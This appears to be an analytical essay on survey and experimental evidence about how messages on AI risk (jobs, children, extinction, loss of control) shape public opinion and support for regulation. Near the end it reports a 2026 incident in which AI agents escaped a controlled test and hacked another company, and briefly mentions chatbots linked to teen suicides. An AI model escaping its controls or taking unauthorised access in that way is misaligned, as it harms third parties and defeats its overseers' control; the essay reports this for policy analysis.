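Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, makes people choose between messages because many people, if asked to rate 18 messages from one to ten, would give nearly all of them similar high scores. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

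Each respondent answered 15 questions with four messages each, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest MaxDiff score is the number of times people chose a message as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by how often it appeared.

Suppose a message was displayed 3,540 times, and people chose it as best 1,240 times and as worst 532 times. Its score would be (1,240 − 532) ÷ 3,540, or 0.2. A message always chosen as best would score 1, and one always chosen as worst would score −1. If people chose at random, each message would be chosen as best and as worst about a quarter of the time each, and would score about zero. With this many displays, chance would move a message's score by about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

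| Theme | Overall result | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strongest among people aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | High, with little difference between its three messages | Strong in the same older group and among women; second choice of non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Mainly Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often worst than best | Strongest at ages 25 to 34 |
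| Mental health | More often worst than best, because of one message | Strongest at ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Last or second-last in most groups; fourth of six at ages 18 to 24 |

The youngest adults ranked two themes below existential risk, so the claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is overstated. Within the jobs and children themes, plain statements of a risk did better than stories or appeals to consensus.

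A theme's rank can depend heavily on a single sentence, as the mental health result shows. People disliked one of its three messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two averaged zero, so the theme's poor score came entirely from that message. With only three messages per theme, a clumsy extinction message could have lowered that theme's score in a similar way, although Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

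### Picking a message is not acting on it

MaxDiff measures which message people pick, so a message could win most of its comparisons without changing any reader's opinion. Participants in this test did not report their opinion of regulation before and after reading, and they did not have to sign or send anything.

The scores are also relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average about zero whether all the messages are compelling or none are. Forced choices can also exaggerate small differences. If every respondent found a jobs message slightly more compelling than an extinction message, the jobs message would win every time, even though leaflets with the two messages might persuade almost the same number of people.

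A message's average score can hide what matters most to a campaign that needs activists. A message that nobody picks as best or worst scores zero. So does one that a quarter of people pick as best and a quarter pick as worst, but a campaign looking for volunteers would probably prefer the second. If 15 percent of people picked an extinction message as best and 40 percent picked it as worst, it would score −0.25, but the 15 percent might include the people most willing to volunteer.

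In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. Although jobs was the theme that won the test, it may therefore lead worried workers to retrain rather than contact a legislator.

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) and sorted them into 20 groups by their attitudes. One group, which it called Tech-Positive Urbanites, used AI eagerly, worried much more than average about their own jobs and joined protests more often. A message about jobs might mobilise this group even if it did little for most workers, but the October test didn't check this.

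The test compared arguments about everyday harms with arguments about more distant dangers. It also left out the argument for ordinary caution, which fits neither group, so we can't tell whether "test dangerous products before release" would have done better than the jobs argument or worse than the extinction argument.

### People rate extinction higher than they rank it

People find the risk of extinction much more compelling when they judge it by itself. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in a YouGov poll, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

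The public finds loss of control, a related risk that doesn't require extinction, even more compelling. In the October 2026 poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, about 8 in 10 Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, including 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos 2026) reports a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

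These polls don't contradict the MaxDiff result, because their respondents gave ratings, not a ranking. An off switch also seems to have no downside, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. But the polls do rule out interpreting the MaxDiff result to mean that Americans find the whole subject of uncontrollable AI silly.

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a top issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The poll found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who did both, or roughly one in thirteen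 of those who expected extinction. Around two-thirds of the voters who named AI as a top issue didn't think extinction likely, so most of them must have had other reasons.

When people answer open questions about AI, they tend to mention familiar harms. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded 1,087 American adults answering such questions aloud in the spring of 2026. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. A few remarked, without prompting, that even the builders of AI don't seem to feel in control of it. Because respondents weren't given a list, their answers are good evidence of what people already worry about. The answers are also consistent with the MaxDiff ranking on jobs.

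The low score for inequality looks less reliable. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, asked voters whether they agreed with public figures' statements about AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement (the share who agree minus the share who disagree) was that AI works against "the working man" and helps to "install a rich and powerful elite". That message is about inequality, though it is also about work and blames an elite. Voters split almost evenly, 32 percent to 31, over the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be civilisation's best creation and that developing it is a moral obligation. Opponents of regulation who rely on such optimism start with less public agreement than critics who blame an elite.

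Whether a message assigns blame may matter as much as its theme. *UK Compass* describes a British test in which people rated five policy messages moment by moment as they listened. The strongest messages named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen instead. A sentence about human extinction describes high stakes but may lack the other three elements. A fair comparison of themes would use messages that all name who is responsible and what should happen instead.

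### Three explanations for extinction's poor showing

Trippenbach and colleagues draw on psychology to explain why extinction messages fail.

- *Mortality avoidance.* According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious and defensive. They protect themselves by playing down the message, avoiding it or holding more firmly to what they already believed.
- *Exponential growth bias.* People underestimate how fast something grows if it keeps doubling. In the old story, a ruler puts one grain on the first square of a chessboard and doubles the number on each square, and by the 64th he owes more than nine billion billion. Warnings that AI could soon improve itself at an increasing rate may therefore feel unrealistic.
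- *The self-reference effect.* People engage more with information that they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child.

The test did not examine any of the three mechanisms, because it neither measured nor deliberately varied people's fear of death, their grasp of growth or how personal each message felt. The researchers acknowledge that they lack direct evidence that any of these mechanisms applies to AI. Their ranking also fits a simpler explanation: most people think extinction is unlikely and prefer to hear about things they expect to happen.

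Some of their own results count against mortality avoidance. The weapons theme beat existential risk even though it was about mass killing. The children theme also did well, and focus-group participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides had been linked to chatbots in news reports. Trippenbach and colleagues also raise *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They answer that audiences in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that people resist a risk because it is unfamiliar, not because it involves death.

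A different experiment gives the self-reference effect somewhat better support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, one version followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics. Both versions raised concern, but the victim stories raised it more.

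The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only story about something that hadn't happened. So a story about a future weapon can be more compelling than stories about familiar harms if readers can picture the victim. Participants rated the victim stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis attributed the extra concern to this vividness. The evidence for that explanation is weaker, because the stories also differed in other ways that could have affected readers' concern. The lesson would also be hard to apply to extinction, because a story about one victim leaves out the scale of the loss, which is the main point of the extinction argument.

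Trippenbach and colleagues also use internet search data to argue that real cases hold people's attention. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the press covered the deaths of a Belgian man, Setzer and Raine. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the Center for AI Safety's statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the coverage of Raine's death. The timing fits this argument, but people who search for a tragedy may only want the news, and the researchers warn that search patterns are volatile.

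If everyday harms do bring in more people, the campaign still has to turn their anger into the right law. Trippenbach and colleagues think a chatbot scandal could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help against catastrophes. But they accept that it might lead only to an age limit on chatbots. Campaigners who worry mainly about extinction disagree about whether to lead with everyday harms. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with those harms and working up to catastrophe.

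### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Some critics worry that warnings about human extinction will make people stop caring about biased algorithms and fake videos. They argue that this suits companies that would rather discuss the distant future than their current products. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three survey experiments with 10,800 people.

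Hoes and Gilardi ran the first experiment on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. In each, they randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

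Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the average difference in ratings between people who read the existential-risk headlines and the control group. An effect of +0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people raising their rating by one point.

| What people rated | Study 1 (1–5 scale) | Study 2 (1–10) | Study 3 (1–5) | Study 3 (1–10) |
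|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | +0.28 (*P* < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (*P* = 0.01) | +0.31 (*P* = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 (*P* < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (*P* = 0.22) | +0.14 (*P* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 (*P* = 0.37) | – | +0.07 (*P* = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms | – | −0.42 (*P* = 0.051) | – | +0.11 (*P* = 0.67) |

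*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these would still fall below 0.05 by chance. The table gives *P* values that they adjusted upwards to allow for this.

The headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause catastrophe. Six of the seven estimated effects on views of present harms are positive, including the only statistically significant one, whereas the effects would have been negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in Study 2, which just misses the usual threshold for significance after adjustment. Study 3 repeated the measurement with more people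 and found a small rise. Its unadjusted *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a slight loss of concern but not with one as large as in Study 2.

Study 2's design may explain the conflicting results, since it included Britons and asked participants to rate one statement about each kind of harm instead of the full set. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but it would be a little too strong to say flatly that existential risk narratives don't distract.

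Before anyone tried to persuade them, people rated AI as less capable of causing catastrophe than of causing present harms, and rated catastrophe as less likely. This supports the simple explanation for extinction's last place in the MaxDiff test. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. People are unlikely to consider a catastrophe for humanity no worse than misinformation, so they may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious.

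The experiments also count against a bolder claim by Trippenbach and colleagues, that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. Five headlines were enough to move the average rating, whereas people who reject a warning in self-defence shouldn't become more inclined to believe it. People may still find the warning a poor reason to sign a petition, which is closer to what the MaxDiff test was meant to measure.

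These experiments can't rule out that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. A survey respondent can easily worry about both, but a legislature has limited committee hours and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this distinction and considers it an open question whether agendas, funding and expertise are being diverted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that attention to present harms has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and has grown in some areas. That is somewhat reassuring, but attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

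### A definition that calms fears of takeover

Conversely, a message about present harms can weaken the case for guarding against a takeover. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, wants people to see how biased AI systems harm poor and minority communities. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that advocates define AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data, then add that "it isn't aware or conscious like humans are".

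In interviews and focus groups, the addition seemed to reassure people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. They began to talk about AI as a technology that humans control. FrameWorks Institute sees this as a benefit, because people who have stopped worrying about takeover can discuss bias. But it would be a serious setback for a campaign to prevent loss of control, because its audience would now reject the premise that control could fail.

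There is much less evidence for this calming effect than the size of the project suggests. FrameWorks Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, comparing people who read a short message with people who read none, but the effects it reports from those experiments concern other beliefs. For instance, explaining how people choose the data, design the system and interpret the results lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 to 6 percent. A message that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful led to 6.5 percent more agreement that biased generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) causes harm.

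The reassuring evidence about takeover comes from small groups. The focus groups, held in August 2023, had 36 participants, and each of the two rounds of interviews had 50. A pilot survey of 250 people also found that the best definitions reduced respondents' focus on AI as a conscious being. But everyone in the pilot read some definition, so there was no control group, and only 21 percent said their understanding had changed.

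The reassurance also depends on a weak inference, because whether a system is conscious has little to do with whether people can control it. The model that kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin didn't need to be conscious to pursue the wrong goal. Campaigners worried about control could therefore accept the whole definition and still argue that a pattern-finding process can do damage nobody intended. The definition weakens their argument only with audiences who think the danger comes from a machine becoming conscious and turning on us, as many people who know AI from films probably do.

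FrameWorks assumes that fear of an AI takeover interferes with concern about bias, but Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of that. The difference may come from the setting. In a two-hour focus group, time spent on killer robots leaves less for biased policing, whereas people filling in a survey can give both a high score. A legislative hearing is more like the focus group because its time is also limited.

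The age of the fieldwork is another reason for caution. FrameWorks began its experiments before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and finished them a few months afterwards, when few people had used such a system for long. Calling AI a process that finds patterns may have sounded right to people who knew it from spam filters and film recommendations, but it may be less convincing now that people can give an AI system a task and return hours later to finished work.

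## Testing whether a message changes opinion, and for how long

The message about jobs placed above the one about extinction in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, but that ranking couldn't show whether either message changes anyone's mind about a law. To find that out, researchers need a survey experiment, ideally one that questions people more than once.

Surveying an audience before and after a speech looks like a cheaper way to test whether a message changes opinion. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told an audience at Harvard that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then gave counterarguments. The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event, and 89 people answered both times. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that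 the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if AI companies carry on unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose between bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, and the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. The mean rose by 6 points, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent of them agreed before it started that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from that pressure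 and how much from persuasion.

### A test with all its parts

Suppose a campaign wants to know whether the prudential or the theory-heavy argument wins more support for a law requiring outside tests of frontier systems. A sound study would have six steps.

1. *Fix the question.* Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish the exact question, the comparison they will make and their rules for excluding careless respondents. The question should describe the law and its main drawback, such as a delay of several months.
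2. *Assign people at random.* Each person reads the prudential argument, the theory-heavy argument or, in the control group, a text of the same length about something else.
3. *Let an opponent answer.* Half of each group also reads a reply, written by someone who really opposes the law.
4. *Ask everyone the question.*
5. *Offer them something to do.* The researchers might offer to forward a message to each person's representative, or to give part of their fee to a campaign on either side.
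6. *Ask again.* Several weeks later, the researchers put the same question to the same people without showing them the arguments again.

Choosing the question in advance stops researchers from asking many questions and then reporting only the answers that changed. In its experiments, the FrameWorks Institute asked about voting and about support for policies such as compulsory audits of training data. But the charts supporting its recommendations show effects only on beliefs about AI, so a reader can't tell whether the messages changed support for any policy. The last wave compared 14 messages with a control group on at least five sets of questions. That makes at least 70 comparisons, enough for three or four to look statistically significant by chance.

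### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

> *n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the share of the control group that supports the law and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. The 15.7 reflects the usual conventions, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's "power") and a 5 percent threshold for significance.

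If 65 percent of the control group supports the law, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.2275. To detect a three-point rise, researchers need 15.7 × 0.2275 ÷ 0.03², or about 4,000 people per group.

| Rise in support from 65% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 360 |
| 5 points | 1,400 |
| 3 points | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 36,000 |

These figures are for comparing one message with no message. If the prudential argument really raises support by four points and the theory-heavy one by three, researchers would need about 34,000 people per argument to detect the difference reliably. With 360 per argument, they would rank the two in the wrong order nearly four times in ten.

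Small tests also tend to overstate the effects of the messages that appear to work. With 360 people per group, a difference has to reach about seven points to be statistically significant. A message with a true three-point effect can reach that threshold only if chance more than doubles its apparent effect, so a campaign that announces its one significant result will probably find a smaller effect when it repeats the test. The FrameWorks groups had only about 225 people each. On a yes-or-no question like this one, groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of 13 points or more, though the scales FrameWorks used, which average several answers, would detect somewhat smaller effects.

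The follow-up requires a larger sample. If a three-point effect halves within a month, detecting what remains takes about 16,000 people per group, and if a quarter of participants don't return, researchers must start with about 21,000 per group. Asking everyone the question before the message as well reduces the number needed, by half if their earlier answers account for half the variation in their later ones. But someone who has just stated an opinion may want to stick to it.

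Experts are especially hard to recruit in these numbers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe), Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and about a tenth took part. Each read one of four texts at random: an explanation of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Field found no significant difference in how the texts changed their views, and suggests that experts have settled worldviews that resist new arguments.

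That may be true, but only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only a shift of around one point on Field's five-point scale, or perhaps a little less because he had asked the same questions beforehand. It would probably have missed the effect of an argument that moved one expert in three by a point.

### What messages about AI have changed

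*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested very short messages on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. One group read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, and another read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4.

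People who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, compared with 2.50 in the control group and 2.55 among people who read both. Only the gap between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant, and at 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average), researchers consider it small. Each of these two groups differed from the control group by about half that much, which is too little to detect reliably with around 480 people per group. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether one sentence about extinction has no effect or a small one.

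Longer messages have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers had some Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, while others read one on its benefits and a control group read only a definition of AI. The risk article described everyday harms, including errors, surveillance, and students who might never learn to write. It made people's expectations 0.80 points more negative, on a seven-point scale, about AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and daily life. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The benefits article made expectations 0.40 points more positive and had no detectable effect on support for regulation.

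These effects may be somewhat biased because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This filter couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The control group had 1,330 people, while the article groups had 877 and 829. If the three groups started out equal in size, about a third of the people assigned to an article were lost, and the impatient ones remained only in the control group. The effects would then partly reflect differences between patient readers and people in general.

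Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran into a similar problem and handled it better. They had planned to exclude people who couldn't name the study's two subjects at the end, but found that the rule would affect the groups unequally, apparently because the control group had read no text. They relaxed the rule, disclosed the change, and published both sets of results, which were broadly similar.

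Brodeur and colleagues divided 2,142 American participants into five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy in buildings, and two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist or scientific study and the other cited a news article. The control group read nothing. Participants then gave their views on AI's effect on the environment and on stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, using scales from −100 to +100.

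| Message | Change in view of AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's risks (7-point scale) | −0.80 | +0.21 |
| Article on AI's benefits (7-point scale) | +0.40 | None detected |
| Text on AI's energy use (−100 to +100) | −29.4 | +5.4 |
| Text on AI's energy savings (−100 to +100) | +20.5 | −4.2 (could be chance) |

In both experiments, the negative message changed support for regulation only about a fifth to a quarter as much as it changed beliefs. The published *P* values and standard errors imply that each effect on support for regulation was about a tenth of a standard deviation. For a rule that 65 percent of people already support, an effect of that size would raise support to about 69 percent.

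The energy result is also less certain than the table suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effect, so they used a one-sided test, which only looks for a change in that direction and gave a *P* value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test gives 0.053, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, or 0.10 without adjustments for differences between respondents. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect effects twice as large as this one.

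Support for regulation may have moved much less than beliefs because it had little room to rise. The control group's average was already +42 for stricter regulation, but only +7 for government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI, and the text on energy savings raised support for those subsidies by 15 points. Brodeur and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the text worked because it was about saving energy in buildings, which is what the subsidies were for. If they are right, a campaigner who wants outside testing of frontier systems needs a message about what the tests would catch, because a generally alarming message will mostly raise alarm about AI rather than support for testing. The text on energy use did raise general alarm, lowering people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity as a whole by about 10 points.

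Citing a scientist rather than the news made little difference. The energy-use text raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and 3.3 when it cited the news, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The source made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI in it. This is weak evidence against arguments from authority, because the texts gave the same facts and differed only in a few words about the source. The study also didn't test a warning from the head of an AI company about his own product.

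None of these researchers surveyed participants again weeks later or measured their behavior. Brodeur and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior by asking which thermostat people would prefer, but nobody had to buy one.

### Lessons from older political subjects

Researchers have studied persuasion on other subjects for much longer. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that nearly all people, whatever their party or background, shift their views in the direction of the information they receive, by similar and usually small amounts. A Democrat and a Republican who disagreed before reading an article still disagree afterwards, but both are slightly closer to its conclusion. If frontier AI follows this pattern, a message that works in one group should work about as well in others, and campaigns may gain less than they hope from matching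 messages to each party's values.

*The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles moved readers' policy views by about half a standard deviation, several times more than the AI messages moved support for regulation, and that the effects lasted at least a month. Length may explain some of the difference, since a full article can give reasons and answer objections, which a paragraph on energy use has no space to do. The subjects may also matter, since support for AI regulation is already high.

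Some messages also persuade more than others, but people can't easily predict which. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on 617 of their own advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. The data came from one testing company's complete archive, so campaigns couldn't leave out their failures. The differences between advertisements were small but large enough to matter in an election. Common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive did little to predict which ones would do best, and what worked in one election often didn't work in another.

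Climate campaigners have faced a similar choice between arguments. Many suspected that warnings about climate risk put people off, and hoped to win more support by citing the same policies' other benefits, such as better health or a stronger economy. Bernauer and McGrath tested this idea in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy* (2016) and found that the new justifications did no better than the old one. Americans had been hearing about climate change for decades by then and had mostly taken sides, so a newer issue such as AI might be easier to reframe.

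In a real campaign, people also hear from opponents. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) first tested which frames people found strong, then presented opposing frames on issues such as whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition reduced its influence without removing it. Their *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) found that opposing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When the messages were days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to keep the opinion they had formed from it.

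This is discouraging for anyone relying on a single burst of advertising to support a bill that takes a year to pass. An industry group that replies in the week of the vote may undo months of a campaign's work, even if its argument is no better. Opponents who speak too early run the same risk.

### How much the kind of argument matters

One view is that the kind of argument doesn't matter much. Most messages about AI regulation move support by a few points, so the gap between two competent ones is likely to be a point or two. Professional campaigners have strong incentives to find types of message that reliably win, but judging by the archive of their tests, they haven't found many. Climate campaigners also didn't gain from changing the justification while keeping the policy. On this view, a clear and specific theory-heavy message could easily beat a vague prudential one, and a campaign would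 do better to write ten messages and test them than to debate which kind to use.

Supporters of the prudential argument can reply that these tests mostly left out opponents. In a survey where nobody objects, a reader may not notice that an argument depends on five disputed claims. Once an opponent attacks the weakest claim, an argument with fewer disputed claims should keep more of its effect. Chong and Druckman's results make this plausible, since strong frames did better than weak ones under competition, and people may consider an argument strong partly because they can't see what to dispute in it. The theories that failed to predict successful advertisements also covered features such as tone, but not the number of disputed premises.

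This reply is reasonable but has not yet been tested. Bingaman and colleagues included a group that read opposing messages, but each message was a single sentence that made a claim without arguing for it. A test would compare how much of each argument's effect remains after people read a good counterargument. If the prudential argument's four-point effect fell to three while the theory-heavy argument's three-point effect fell to zero, the gap would be three points, which a study with about 4,000 people in each group could detect. If both effects halved, the gap would be half a point, and no campaign could afford a study large enough to detect it.

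Until someone runs that test, campaigners should doubt any claim that one kind of argument beats another by ten points, especially if the claim is based on a few hundred respondents. A difference of one or two points could still matter in a close referendum, but few AI laws are decided by referendum. In a campaign aimed at legislators, a difference that small probably matters less than whether the argument supports the particular law and whether the person making it can answer questions about it.

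## Using real incidents to make severe risks believable

Campaigners whose audience doubts that something could happen can look for a case where it did. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, without either company knowing at first. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, it was the first publicly known attack of its kind planned and carried out by AI agents alone. Within a month, the research firm Engagious was testing the incident as an argument for regulation.

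### A script that changed between rounds

Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see their reaction to each sentence.

The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason catastrophic risks deserved attention. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious wrote a four-step script that replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", with the danger now seeming plausible to both conservatives and liberals after sounding like conjecture in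 July.

1. *Current problems:* jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. *Emerging problems:* the Hugging Face incident.
3. *Future problems:* people using AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI threatening people by itself.
4. *Government action:* six safeguards that companies won't adopt on their own.

Engagious had expected to go straight from current problems to future ones, but found that it needed a real case in between.

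The six safeguards were testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch", tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. In July, participants backed all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only these measures may therefore not need to cite the incident. It is more useful to someone proposing a stricter rule, such as a ban.

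The comparison between July and August is weak evidence that the incident caused the change. Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced an ineffective claim, that AI makes people dumber, with one that scored much better, that AI is dehumanising. Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made listeners who already thought so less resistant. Its two-page summary doesn't give scores or the number of participants, so we can't tell how large the change was.

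A better test would change only that passage and assign listeners at random. It would also need a control group that hears neither the incident nor the executives' warnings, because conservatives might have responded better to the August script even if it had contained no evidence of danger.

### Why a case can replace a premise

After the incident, a campaigner who said that AI could escape its makers' control could point out that some agents had just done so. Previously, she had to rely on disputed claims about goals and power to explain why it might happen. A listener who accepts the facts of the incident doesn't need a theory of how AI behaves to accept that such an escape is possible.

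But the incident supports some premises of the theory-heavy argument far better than others.

| Premise | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is feasible and near | Little, since skill at hacking is a long way from being better than people at everything |
| A very capable system can have any goal | Support for a weaker claim, that a system may do things its makers didn't intend |
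| Most goals reward seeking power | One example of agents taking access that nobody had given them |
| Human control will fail | One failure, which was not permanent |
| The long future matters greatly | Nothing |

The account of the incident therefore moves a listener from "this is science fiction" to "this could go badly wrong", but the campaigner still has to argue that AI could end humanity, which is far worse than a hacked company. The script in the August groups went from one to the other in a single step, and people seem to have accepted this, though they might not have if an opponent had been present.

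People also need less trust to believe a report of an incident than to believe an executive's warning, which they can dismiss as marketing. Some trust is still necessary because most of what we know about this incident comes from the two companies, but OpenAI was admitting to an embarrassment and Hugging Face was the victim. Both companies said outside specialists had helped them investigate.

### When an event opens a chance for a law

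*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, helps explain why some disasters lead to laws. It describes three streams that usually run separately: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. When the three meet, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly. A disaster can open one, but mainly for people who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

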